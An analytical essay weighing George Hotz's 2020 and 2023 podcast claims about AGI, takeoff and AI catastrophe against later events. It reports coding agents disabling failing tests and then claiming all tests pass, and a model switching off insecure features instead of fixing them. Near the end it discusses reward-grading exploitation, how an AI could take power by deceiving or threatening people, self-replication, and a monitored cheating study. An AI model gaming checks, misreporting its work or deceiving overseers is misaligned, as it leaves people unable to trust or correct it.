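# George Hotz on AGI and AI catastrophe in his 2020 and 2023 Lex Fridman interviews

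## What Hotz said about AGI and catastrophe in the two interviews

George Hotz is a programmer who became known in August 2007 as the first person to unlock an iPhone for use with any phone carrier. He then worked briefly at Facebook and at Google, where he was part of Project Zero, a team that finds security flaws in other companies' software and publishes them after 90 days, fixed or not. His 2019 interview with the researcher and podcaster Lex Fridman, *George Hotz* (Lex Fridman Podcast #31), covers those years. Hotz has since founded comma.ai, which sells a windscreen-mounted device that steers a car while the driver watches the road, and tiny corp, which writes neural-network software called tinygrad and set out to sell a computer that can run large AI models at home.

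Hotz returned to Fridman's podcast twice. Episode #132 came out on 22 October 2020, a few months after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. Episode #387 came out on 29 June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. Both conversations are mostly about cars, code and chips, but the two men also discussed whether machines will replace or destroy people.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the breadth of human ability. Hotz said in 2023 that he doesn't much like the term, and that general intelligence just means whatever humans have. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human across most tasks. Hotz had in mind an agent so far ahead of people that it could manipulate them completely. Takeoff is the transition from AGI to superintelligence. Hotz doubts there will be a fast or "hard" takeoff, in which the transition takes days to months, usually because AI systems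 are improving AI systems.

### How good the record is

The records of the two episodes differ in quality. Episode #387 has a human-made transcript, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*, which labels every remark with a speaker and a time. It has small errors ("petaflop" appears as "paid flop"), but there is seldom doubt about who is talking. Its timestamps run about six and a half minutes earlier than those in the chapter list on the episode page, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *George Hotz*, so the exchange about catastrophe that begins at 00:13:55 in the transcript falls under a chapter marked 20:20.

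The source for #132 is the machine-made captions in Lex Fridman Podcast's *George Hotz*. They seem to lack some short replies and have no speaker names, so a reader has to work out from the content who said what. This is usually easy, because Fridman asks and Hotz answers, and because only Hotz runs comma.ai. But when they discuss when self-driving cars will arrive, one line gives the 2020s and the next gives the later part of the 2020s, and either man could have said either line.

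A three-hour interview shows fairly well what a person is willing to assert and how his opinions fit together, but it is a poor guide to how likely he thinks anything is. Hotz jokes constantly, rarely attaches dates to his claims, and puts no probability on catastrophe in either conversation. He also revises his answers as he talks. His answer on whether AI will kill everyone changes substantially within about three minutes, so quoting only the first or second half of it misrepresents him.

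### Replacement within a lifetime

In #132 Hotz said he could remember three days that had radically changed how he thinks, and that he would pay $100,000 to have another one tomorrow. On one of them he discovered Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing about the singularity, the point past which technology transforms the world in ways nobody can foresee. Yudkowsky is now the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, and Fridman assumed this message was what had struck Hotz. Hotz said he meant an older text, which he did not name. He didn't think it mentioned AI safety at all, and he guessed that Yudkowsky would denounce it today.

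He took from it a picture of two lines on a graph. Computers double in power every 18 months, humans stay where they are, and the lines have not crossed yet. Doubling every 18 months multiplies computing power by about a hundred in ten years and about a million in thirty, which explains why the picture made such an impression. The conclusion also depends little on the starting point, since underestimating the human brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand delays the crossing by only 15 years. The argument assumes that the doubling will continue and, less securely, that computing power can stand in for ability.

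Hotz concluded that "in my lifetime, humans are going to be replaced". This is the firmest timeline statement in #132, but it is loose. He was 33 in 2023, so an ordinary lifespan would end around 2070, and he also told Fridman that he wants to live forever, which makes the timeline looser still. He was still making the argument in 2023. In #387 he described a meme he had made that paired a photograph of Ronald Reagan with one of Joe Biden, and a computer from 1980 with one from 2020, to show that only the computers had changed.

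In #132, Fridman asked whether there would be a single moment of transformation or whether it had already begun, and Hotz replied, "We're definitely in the Singularity now". By this he meant that the whole world is on one network, the bandwidth between people keeps rising, and the result is "one world and a monoculture". He added that he hadn't called this a good thing. Nothing he described requires a machine that can think, so the remark is not an AGI prediction, though it sounds more like a forecast of imminent AGI than anything else in the interview. Hotz returned to the monoculture in 2023 as part of his account of how things end.

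Hotz's work on cars doesn't imply a date for AGI either. He called driving "a pretty complete subset" of general intelligence and said his real reason for working on it was that the tools comma.ai builds would help with general intelligence. But he declined to debate whether a car that could drive itself anywhere would count as generally intelligent. He liked the self-driving car as a goal because nobody could dispute that someone had built it, whereas he said it is very easy to fool yourself about general intelligence.

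### "A long way away"

Near the end of #387, at 03:05:15, Fridman asked who would win the race to AGI. Hotz said he didn't know about AGI and added, "I think we're a long way away from that." He then returned to search engines and said he would not be surprised if Bing overtook Google within five years.

About half an hour earlier, Hotz had made a prediction that seems to point the other way. He was explaining why he didn't use AI coding tools, which he compared to a cheap freelancer occasionally taking over his keyboard. He expected to start using them a little in two years and to rely on them heavily in five. When he began, "And then in 10 years…", Fridman cut in to ask what role would finally be left for the human programmer. "Nothing," said Hotz (02:32:48). He added that it was over for humans in everything, not just programming, and that the niche left to people would keep shrinking.

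The closest Hotz comes to dated AI forecasts in the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript is in predictions about his own habits as a programmer. He expected to use AI lightly by mid-2025 and rely on it heavily by mid-2028, and he left a sentence about 2033 unfinished. A little later he added that "in a few years" he could see himself describing a small code change in a chat channel and having a finished version, ready to merge, within 30 seconds. Neither interview includes a year for AGI.

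Hotz's two statements from 2023 are compatible, since he can think that people will eventually lose every niche and that this is far off. Together with his 2020 remark, they suggest a date for AGI some decades out but before he dies. Either 2045 or 2060 would fit, and only an arrival within a few years of the 2023 interview would plainly count against "a long way".

Hotz thought AGI was a long way off, despite the graph that had impressed him so much. He likes to measure computing power in people, and counts one person as 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion operations a second. In #387 he mentioned that comma.ai's own cluster had reached 40 petaflops, "about two people", so by his own measure the company already had more computing power than one person. He was also planning to sell consumers a box with almost one petaflop for $15,000. At that price, a person's worth of computing power would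 cost a little over $300,000, and if power at a given price really doubled every 18 months, a single $15,000 box would match a person by about the end of 2029. Hotz did not do that calculation, and he would not have taken the answer as a date for AGI. He told Fridman that some operations do far more useful work than others, and that a network with random settings does nothing however fast it runs. He thought the right kind of training was missing, which is why he was so sure that even a "GPT-12" would fall short.

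### "Yes, but maybe for a different reason"

Hotz, who has a reputation for dismissing AI doom, called the idea of a machine rebelling against its creator B-movie garbage. But in 2019 he said that humanity, on its present path with technology, was "in big trouble" as a species (captions of Lex Fridman Podcast #31). When Fridman asked him in 2023 whether he agreed with Yudkowsky that AI will almost surely kill everyone, Hotz replied, "Yes, but maybe for a different reason" (00:14:09).

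Hotz began by asking why nuclear weapons haven't killed everyone. He answered that they are too blunt to be useful. A country that goes to war normally wants to dominate its enemy, and it can't dominate irradiated rubble, so nobody presses the big red button. He said AI comes with a little red button that people will press, and he blamed human nature for this rather than the machine.

The tactical usefulness of AI plausibly explains why people will use it against each other more freely than they use warheads. It explains much less well why everyone dies. Rifles are tactically useful too, and centuries of small uses have not led to extinction. Hotz still has to explain how many limited uses of AI would add up to general ruin, and when Fridman asked him to, he changed the subject from war to entertainment.

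Hotz called wireheading, which means giving up ordinary life for direct or machine-made pleasure, the "most obvious way" for the species to end, though he did not say it was the most likely. People would stare at an infinite TikTok and forget to eat or, in a milder version, stop having children. He had explained the mechanism a few minutes earlier. In David Foster Wallace's novel *Infinite Jest*, a film is so absorbing that viewers will cut off a finger to see it again. Hotz doubted that any fixed recording could hold a human brain like that, but thought a generative model could, by making new material as it went. He reckoned that about one humanity's worth of intelligence was then behind what people watched. With a hundred humanities' worth behind it, he said, "you're done". He expected that other people would be using the machine to do this.

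Hotz had raised the idea before 2023. In #132 he recommended *Infinite Jest* as a book about wireheading, and the opening minutes of the Lex Fridman Podcast captions include the suggestion, almost certainly his, that we see no alien civilisations because they either blew themselves up or settled into permanent artificial bliss.

Hotz himself raised the objection that it would be hard to get all of humanity, because people vary and those who can resist the screen will be the ones who keep having children. Fridman likewise remarked on how diverse humanity is and how many weirdos it contains. Hotz replied that human diversity is shrinking, along with the rest of the planet's biodiversity, because of interconnectedness. The monoculture he described in 2020 supports his argument here, because one trap can catch nearly everyone if they are all on the same network.

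When Fridman said there would still be a man in Texas with a bunker, Hotz agreed and revised his answer (00:17:10). He said AI would kill "everything we call society today" but not the species, because that is incredibly hard to do. He thought some people would know how to live without the rest of society and would rebuild, probably along Amish lines and with strong taboos against technology.

Hotz's view still allows for catastrophe, though he has real disagreements with Yudkowsky about the mechanism and the last survivors. The end of society, as he describes it, is consistent with billions of deaths. When Fridman's next question supposed that AI had destroyed 99% of humanity, Hotz neither accepted the figure nor objected to it.

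He also expected the AIs to die. Hotz was sure that superintelligence would come well before what he calls robustness, the ability of a machine to survive, repair and reproduce itself without human civilisation. A bird can do all of this in a forest, but a robot needs microchips, and making them takes a fabrication plant, which in turn takes almost all of modern industry. When Fridman suggested a 3D printer that prints 3D printers, Hotz asked how it would etch the silicon. An AI that brought society down would therefore also destroy its own means of reproduction. The objection that a superintelligence would foresee this and hold off is weaker against Hotz than against someone who fears a scheming machine, because in his account people do the damage and nobody needs to have planned the result.

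His attachment to robustness leads him to a view on which human extinction is bearable if something worthwhile comes after it. Late in #387 (02:38:49), he said that if AIs went on to build a vibrant and diverse civilisation across the universe, then "more power to them, we'll die". He called it horrific if they instead turned everything into paperclips and then died out themselves. He also told Fridman that he had come to believe in a creator, and that if people mess it all up and die out, God will try again.

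## His claims about language models, against what the models have since done

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model over vast amounts of text so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually came next. Hotz thought this would never be enough for general intelligence. In #132 he called GPT-3 overhyped and said nobody was going to get general-purpose intelligence by scaling up to "GPT-12". In #387 he gave the same answer and blamed cross-entropy loss, the score used in this training (00:09:11). OpenAI has only numbered its models up to 6, but his claim was about the score, and there is now a good deal of evidence on that.

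### Cross-entropy and compression

For a single token, measured in bits, the loss is

loss = −log2 p(next token)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If p was 0.5 the token costs 1 bit, and if p was 0.25 it costs 2. Every halving of the probability adds a bit, and a certain prediction that comes true costs nothing. Pretraining pushes down the average.

In 2020 Hotz gave little argument for his claim that this was not the loss function of general intelligence, and treated it as obvious. In 2023 he offered an example. He had asked ChatGPT to help him write raps, and they came out like the ones people post in the comments under a beat on YouTube, which he called "mid". Presumably he meant that a model trained to match everything people write will produce average writing. But to get a low loss on everything, a model also has to predict the lyrics of good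 rappers well, so it must have learned some of their skill. The difficulty is getting the model to use that skill on request.

Hotz's claim is also hard to reconcile with his 2020 statement that lossless compression is equivalent to intelligence. He discovered the Hutter Prize on another of the three days that changed how he thinks, and spent the next six months trying to win it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter offers the prize for shrinking a gigabyte of Wikipedia text without losing a character. Its premise is that a program can store a text in very few bits only if it can guess what comes next, which in an encyclopedia takes knowledge of the world.

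An arithmetic coder turns those guesses into a file. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the slice for the actual token, then divides that slice the same way for the following token, and so on to the end of the text. If a text has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the last slice is 1/16 wide, and identifying it takes about 4 bits. The losses on the three tokens are 1, 2 and 1 bits, which also add up to 4. A receiver with the same model can retrace the slices and recover the text exactly. So the total cross-entropy loss on a text equals the size of the compressed file to within a bit or two.

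Hotz knew that a language model's cross-entropy corresponds to the size of a compressed file. In the captions of the 2020 interview, he explains how an arithmetic coder uses a model's predictions to compress text, and Fridman's next question is about GPT-3. If compression is intelligence, then a GPT-12 with a much lower cross-entropy loss ought to be much more intelligent. In 2023 Hotz again described the loss as a way to "maximize compression", but gave that as his reason for thinking it would fail.

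The Hutter Prize counts the size of the decompression program as well as the compressed file, which gives Hotz a limited defense. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, far too large for compressing a one-gigabyte text, so a huge network could have a low loss and still be a bad compressor. But the sender and receiver could avoid sending the parameters by each training the same network from the same short code as they process the text.

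A better defense of Hotz's claim draws on AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which Hotz says he finally understood at the same time. One part of AIXI predicts what it will observe, giving more weight to shorter programs that fit the data so far. The other part picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Compression covers only the prediction. Hotz doesn't draw this distinction in either interview, and "equivalent" is still too strong a word, but the distinction helps make sense of the remedy he proposed in 2023.

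### "RL in fancy environments"

Hotz said that you would probably need "RL in fancy environments" to get something AGI-like. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a model acts, is scored on the result and is adjusted to score higher. Later in the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript (01:20:23), he says that AlphaGo and MuZero, two game-playing systems from Google DeepMind, impressed him far more than ChatGPT, because they play better than any human while language models were writing middle-school essays. Both game-playing systems became strong through RL. Hotz's car company, comma.ai, was working on a similar plan. It trained a model on driving video to predict the next frame, and meant to use that model as a simulator in which a driving system could learn by RL, losing points whenever a human would have taken the wheel.

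The AI labs soon did something similar with text. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Both began as ordinary pretrained language models. Their developers then gave them problems with checkable answers, let them write out long chains of reasoning, and rewarded the chains that ended correctly. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that the earlier model GPT-4o scored 12% on a 15-question mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, while o1 scored 74%, with one attempt at each question. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described a cleaner test of Hotz's idea, in which the researchers applied RL to a pretrained model without first training it on worked examples. The model's score on the same contest rose from 15.6% to 71%.

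This was the best technical call Hotz made in either interview. He identified what was missing more than a year before o1, although the environments didn't have to be very fancy, and a list of problems with an answer key was enough to start with. His dismissal of pretraining was less justified, because RL can only reward a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one, and a network with random weights never would.

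Researchers disagree about how much of the resulting ability comes from RL. Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but with a few hundred, the pretrained models they had started from solved as many and often more. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a better than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had mostly taught the models to find on the first attempt solutions that the pretrained models could already find, and had made them lose a few others.

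Wen, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that this way of counting gives credit for lucky answers. A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and with hundreds of attempts it often will. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the RL-trained model stayed ahead of its base model however many attempts they allowed. Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and found that it could solve some problems its starting model could not solve in any number of attempts. The starting model was small and had already learned from R1's output, so the result may not hold for the largest systems.

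If Yue and colleagues are right, most of the reasoning ability was there after pretraining, and cross-entropy got a long way towards a level Hotz said it would never reach. If their critics are right, RL created some of that ability. I lean towards a mixture, because RL seems to add more when it is longer and more varied. The distinction matters less in practice than it might appear, because a right answer among 255 wrong ones is no use to anybody who can't tell which it is. Either way, nobody will now find out what a pure cross-entropy GPT-12 can do, because every leading developer adds RL.

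### Long-term memory

Hotz also complained in 2020 that GPT models had no long-term memory. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens at once and could not use anything earlier. Fridman suggested widening that window. Hotz granted that this would produce some cool things but doubted that it would ever produce a system that could "build me a rocket ship".

In 2023, Hotz thought it strange that a language model keeps everything it knows in its weights, whereas people have a hippocampus, and he expected future models to be smaller, to loop on themselves and to look things up in a retrieval system (01:25:06). Retrieval is now routine. So is looping, if he meant that a model should work over its own output, as reasoning models do. If he meant a looped architecture, that took longer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in November that GLM-5.4 was the first model from the Chinese lab Z.ai to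 use a looped transformer, which passes its data through the same layers repeatedly.

His claim about "smaller" models looks wrong, at least for models with published weights. The largest such model Hotz knew of in June 2023 had 65 billion parameters, and R1 has 671 billion, though it uses only about 37 billion for each token. The memory problem has eased but not gone away. Context windows have grown to a million tokens and agents keep notes in files, but a model normally finishes a month of work with the same weights it started with, so it retains only what is in its context or notes.

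### The programming forecasts

Hotz's forecast that he would be using AI coding tools a little by mid-2025 was about right. After o1-preview came out, he called it the first model capable of programming at all, according to The Decoder's *George Hotz says coding agents will be "one of the most costly mistakes"*. By May 2026 he had spent six months testing AI agents, including on tinygrad. His forecast that he would rely heavily on AI coding tools has until mid-2028 to come true.

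His forecast that AI would write small code changes on request, such as a new base for a logarithm in tinygrad (02:35:06), came true early. In May 2025, less than two years after the interview, OpenAI and GitHub both released agents that could turn a written request into a pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase). The early agents took minutes rather than the 30 seconds he had imagined, but this difference hardly matters.

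Hotz was too cautious about what language models could do for programmers in general. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's October securities filing, that the company's own model wrote over 90% of its code contributions that month. Anthropic also reported over 45 times as much code per engineer per day as in 2024. Anthropic sells the model and is not a typical employer, but the first figure would have sounded absurd in 2023. The second would probably alarm Hotz, who was proud that tinygrad could run large models in 2,700 lines and thinks that if an AI tool helps you write code, your library probably has too much boilerplate.

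Hotz expressed the same view throughout his later writing. In *AI coding*, Hotz (2025) argued that the best model of a programming AI is a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. You give it a prompt, it gives you code, and if the code is wrong, you are often better off changing the prompt and running it again. He thought English was a poor source language because it is imprecise, it has no specification to check the output against, and a change in one part of a prompt can alter everything. He added that he was against hype rather than AI, and that people should use the tools where they help.

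He also cited a finding that AI makes programmers feel 20% faster but makes them 19% slower. This matches a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Willison wrote up the trial when it came out in July 2025. It was good evidence, but it covered experienced developers working on their own projects with tools from early 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher whom Hotz praises in #387, wrote in a February 2026 post quoted by Willison that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

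By then Hotz was becoming more doubtful. In 2023 he had said he didn't doubt the models would become useful to him, then match and surpass him. In May 2026 he wrote in *The Eternal Sloptember* that "Agents cannot program" and predicted that adopting them would be one of the most costly mistakes in the history of software. He described an agent as a statistical model that mimics the distribution of programming, which repeats the GPT-12 argument. He now thought language models would never really be able to code and that the field needed world models, systems that learn how an environment behaves. The Decoder also relays his example of models that disable a failing test and then report that every test has passed.

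There is some support for this. Willison described a game developer who let Claude Fable 5 work with great autonomy and was happy with the results. But when the developer asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to fix the problems from a security review, it switched off the insecure features. Karpathy finds agents' code bloated and sometimes "really gross", but still thinks a person who uses agents well can work more than ten times faster. He and Hotz disagree much more about whether the code is worth having than about how it looks.

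Two months after that post, Hotz sounded milder. Galstian (2026), in *Geohot on LLMs*, an article for a company that sells coding tools, reports that Hotz ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on his own machine and got useful work out of it. Hotz now described the productivity gains as real but limited. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents cannot program, unless "program" means something more than producing useful code.

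### Mimicry, mathematics and the rocket ship

Hotz wrote that agents' output is broken in ways that are getting harder to detect, and that this is exactly what an increasingly accurate statistical model would produce. But a model that makes fewer mistakes would look much the same to a reviewer. Distinguishing fewer mistakes from better-hidden ones requires a check that work can't pass just by looking plausible.

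In mathematics, a proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from the steps before, however convincing the prose. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model settled that decades-old question in December with a counterexample, and that a formal version of the argument passed the checkers. Another counterexample found with AI showed that the Jacobian conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) noted that this counterexample is very quick to verify and very unlikely to be found by brute force. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months.

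These results count against the mimicry argument, because nobody had written down a solution for the models to imitate. They also count against the compiler comparison, because the statement of an open problem is already precise and no compiler will turn it into a proof. In #387 Hotz laughed at how people call a new ability brilliant and then, 20 years later, mechanical, as they did with chess. His own account of programming made a similar change in just over two years, from a human skill that machines would surpass to a kind of compilation.

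Hotz's doubt about the rocket ship stands for now, because no AI system has run a project like that from start to finish, but the reason he gave for it is now much weaker. The best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and Willison has had two of them each build a complete, working game from a single prompt. A proof can be checked in seconds and a game by playing it, but a rocket engine has to survive on a test stand, and the people who build one spend years dealing with suppliers, cracked parts and requirements that turn out to be wrong.

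Benchmarks are a poor guide to general intelligence because their writers need tasks they can score, and RL also works best on those tasks. Benchmarks can also leave out collaboration. According to AI Engineer's account of a talk by METR's Joel Becker, task-length evaluations compare humans working without AI to agents working without human help, which is not how most software gets written. Usage figures are even less informative, because they show that people find a tool worth using, and a tool such as a calculator can be useful without being generally intelligent. If general intelligence is whatever humans have, as Hotz says, then the evidence has to include the slow, messy work that nobody has yet found a way to score.

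### The search forecasts

Hotz did worse on search. In #387 he said a language model able to cite its sources would "kill Google" (01:26:04). He expected Google to lose first place by the end of the decade. The transcript is garbled at that point, but he seems to have meant first place among websites. He thought Bing might pass Google within five years, and said he would bet equally on a startup.

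Four months before the episode came out, Bing launched a chatbot that cited its sources, but this made little difference to its market share. The web-analytics company StatCounter estimates that Google had between 92% and 93% of the world's search traffic in mid-2023 and Bing had a little under 3%. By late 2025 Google had about 90% and Bing about 4%. At that rate Bing would need roughly 50 years to catch up. Hotz's five years end in mid-2028.

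StatCounter counts the visits that search engines send to other websites, so it misses people who ask a chatbot and never click a link. That makes his bet on a startup more plausible. Similarweb, another analytics company, ranked ChatGPT's website fifth in the world by 2025, with Google still first, and the forecast has a few years left. But Google has put AI-written answers with links at the top of its results since May 2024. When Fridman suggested that Google might build such a thing, Hotz said "Maybe," but then said he would count them out.

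## His doubts about fast takeoff and machines acting on their own, against trends and incidents

Hotz doesn't expect any method to take AI suddenly from human level to far beyond it. In #132, Fridman said he thought the singularity would come from the collective intelligence of people rather than from a single AGI system. Hotz agreed and, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast captions, added that he didn't really believe in a "hard take off" and didn't think AI was "all that different in kind" from what people had already been building. He gave no argument for either remark, though the 18-month doubling graph he took from Yudkowsky's early writing came closest.

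### What the doubling argument leaves out

A hundredfold gain takes about 6.6 doublings (log2 100), or ten years at 18 months per doubling. At that rate, the computers improve by about 59% a year, which is very fast for an industry but gives everybody years of notice.

The graph covers only the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. Developers can also spend more and find algorithms that need less computing for the same result. These gains multiply, so the doublings add up. Suppose, for illustration, that budgets double every year and better algorithms halve the computing needed every year. Together with the improvement in chips, that makes about 2.7 doublings a year, and the hundredfold gain takes two and a half years instead of ten. No budget can double forever, but a forecast based on chips alone will underestimate the speed of progress.

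AI doing AI research is a more serious omission, because it could shorten the doubling time. If each doubling took three-quarters as long as the one before, starting from 18 months, the first ten would take under six years instead of 15. Mathematically, infinitely many would fit into six years, though physical limits would stop the process at some point. If research gets harder faster than AI can help with it, each doubling takes longer and growth doesn't run away. Whether there is a hard takeoff depends on which effect is stronger, and projecting a fixed 18-month doubling time means assuming that they balance.

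Hotz proposed a slower timeline in August 2023, the day after he debated Yudkowsky on YouTube. He predicted in a blog post, *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), that the rise of thinking machines would be "slow and predictable", like the rise of the machines that replaced muscle. He estimated the computing power of all the world's computers at 2 zettaflops (a zettaflop is a billion trillion operations a second) and that of all its people at 160,000 zettaflops, using his usual figure of 20 petaflops for each of 8 billion people. Computers would need about 16 doublings to catch up. He reckoned that the world was adding half a zettaflop a year and assumed a doubling time of four years.

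At four years per doubling, sixteen doublings would have machines catching up in the late 2080s, when Hotz would be about 97. At his old rate of 18 months, they would catch up in 2047. The first rate measures the world's total stock of computing and the second measures the power of a typical computer, but his four-year figure is also wrong. Adding half a zettaflop a year to a stock of two is 25% growth. If production grows in step with the stock, as he assumed, the stock doubles in about three years, which moves the date to the early 2070s. These dates span forty years, so very little can be concluded from the argument about when machines will catch up.

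In his post, Hotz also argues from the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. He thought the brain was close to this limit, and that today's chips were between 10 and 10,000 times less efficient than the limit and would reach it soon. A commenter on *Summary of and thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky debate* put the brain's energy use at about 10,000 times the limit, which would leave far more room for improvement. Hotz's conclusion is weak even if his figures are right, because a brain has to run on 20 watts inside a skull, while a 100-megawatt data centre has the power supply of five million brains.

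### The trend so far

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen over many releases rather than in one leap.

Nothing in that record looks like a jump from human level to far beyond it in days or months, so Hotz's doubt has held up so far. The record is weaker evidence about the next few years. The points on the index have no natural unit, so a steady rise in the score needn't mean a steady rise in what models can do in the world.

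The ingredient missing from Hotz's graph has also begun to appear, since Anthropic's model now writes most of the company's code. Coding is only one part of AI research, so this doesn't show how much of the research AI does.

AI could also take over a good share of the research without speeding it up much. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.33 times as fast (1/0.75). At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. This calculation ignores the help AI gives people with the rest of their work and the time experiments spend waiting for chips. Still, it shows how AI could take over most of the research while progress looked fairly ordinary, with most of the speed-up coming near the end.

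Researchers interpret this in opposite ways. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. Their position is the closer of the two to Hotz's in 2020, and much better argued. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned that AI systems could take control away from people. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit flaws in the grading.

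### Why slow progress can still go badly

Christiano is one of the best-known defenders of a gradual takeoff, which makes his views awkward for anyone who takes comfort in the idea. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to 2008, when Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky that AI would change the world gradually, as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions did.

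Hotz and Yudkowsky spent much of their debate on speed. According to the timestamped notes in *Summary of and thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky debate*, Hotz accepted early on that an AI could improve itself, but he called it an extraordinary claim that intelligence could "go critical" on a server farm and kill everyone with microscopic machines. Yudkowsky replied that the danger doesn't depend on that rate of progress, only on a large enough gap between AI and people. Hotz kept returning to timing. He said people need to know it to decide when to shut the AI down, and that more time would let them solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. Yudkowsky laughed at this and said he had seen the people working on alignment and they were not going to solve it.

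Hotz also said there would be no superintelligence within ten years, meaning by August 2033. That is more definite than anything he told Fridman. In his closing summary, he treated fast takeoff as something he and Yudkowsky had both dismissed. Yudkowsky repeated that he hadn't dismissed it, but didn't think his case depended on it.

Yudkowsky had the better of this exchange, partly because Hotz had already granted the main point. A commenter on the same page quotes Hotz at 15:08 agreeing that if the intelligences are "billions of times smarter than humanity", then "yeah, we're in trouble." A gap in intelligence that widens slowly still becomes dangerous if it keeps widening, and people will be safe only if they have already prepared. Hotz is right that time is valuable, but he needs some reason to think people will use it well.

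Hotz's own account of catastrophe doesn't need a sudden jump either. In his account, people could watch an endless feed and stop having children over several generations. Yet seven weeks after telling Fridman's audience that AI would kill everything we call society, he imagined an economy that doubles every two years and wrote that it "doesn't sound like doom, that sounds awesome!" Such an economy would grow about a thousandfold in twenty years, which might be awesome, but the growth rate alone doesn't determine who would run it.

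### A machine that can't make its own chips

In #387, Hotz supported his claim that superintelligence will come before robustness (00:18:30) by comparing two "stacks" of life. The biological stack started with molecules that could copy themselves, so reproduction is at its core, while the silicon stack has come a long way without it. Fridman proposed swarms of simple robots, like ants, but Hotz answered that ants are made of cells that can each reproduce. When Fridman suggested a repair shop, Hotz said that was moving away from robustness. He conceded that people could perhaps build a machine with a chip factory inside it, but said it would be massive. Fridman guessed that a company of 115 people might be able to reproduce itself, but Hotz thought it would take most of society.

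He was talking about which comes first, and he didn't think self-reproducing machines were impossible. He told Fridman he would be interested in building one. In the captions for the opening minutes of the 2020 interview, a speaker who is almost certainly Hotz says that a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself, would be enough to take over the universe in a million years.

So far he looks right about the order, since AI systems have settled famous problems in mathematics while still running on chips that they can't make without people. But an AI can take power without being able to survive without people. Kings ruled the farmers and blacksmiths they depended on. An AI that needs chip factories has a reason to keep the factories and their workers, but that need is no reason to leave the present owners in charge. It could get people to run the factories by paying, deceiving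 or threatening them.

The argument does make it unlikely that an AI trying to survive would kill everybody at once, since its hardware would fail within years and nobody would be left to replace it. This dependence also gives people some leverage, because they could stop making chips if they noticed the danger in time and acted together. They would lose that leverage once robots could collectively run the mines, power stations and factories, even if no single robot were as self-sufficient as a bird. Hotz's standard for robustness is therefore stricter than a takeover requires.

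Yudkowsky objected to the silicon part of the argument. Late in the debate, Hotz called self-replication a pipe dream, and Yudkowsky pointed to bacteria. Hotz asked whether the AIs would use biology instead of silicon, and Yudkowsky said that of course they wouldn't stay with silicon. Bacteria prove that very small self-copying factories are possible, but Yudkowsky's answer works only for someone who already grants that an AI could design one to replace a chip factory.

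Software can also copy itself without a chip factory, because it only needs another computer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) assesses current models for five risks, including self-replication and uncontrolled AI research and development. If chip production stopped, such a program would eventually die out, but existing computers could keep it running for years.

### "Sci-fi B movie garbage"

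In episode #387, Fridman described to Hotz a program that gets onto the internet, spreads and installs itself. Hotz replied, "Not real." He had just called the idea of a machine rebelling against its creator "sci-fi B movie garbage" (01:48:59), and he said that if a machine writes viruses, it is because a human told it to. He worried instead about bad people using the machine.

He claimed that machines won't turn against their makers, and that a machine does harm only when somebody has asked it to. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, is a controlled test of something close to the second claim. It studied hacking exercises in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters inside a simulated network. Each exercise has rules about what the model may attack, and nobody prompted the models to break them. A second AI model read the full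 record of each run and flagged any action that was off limits or outside the task.

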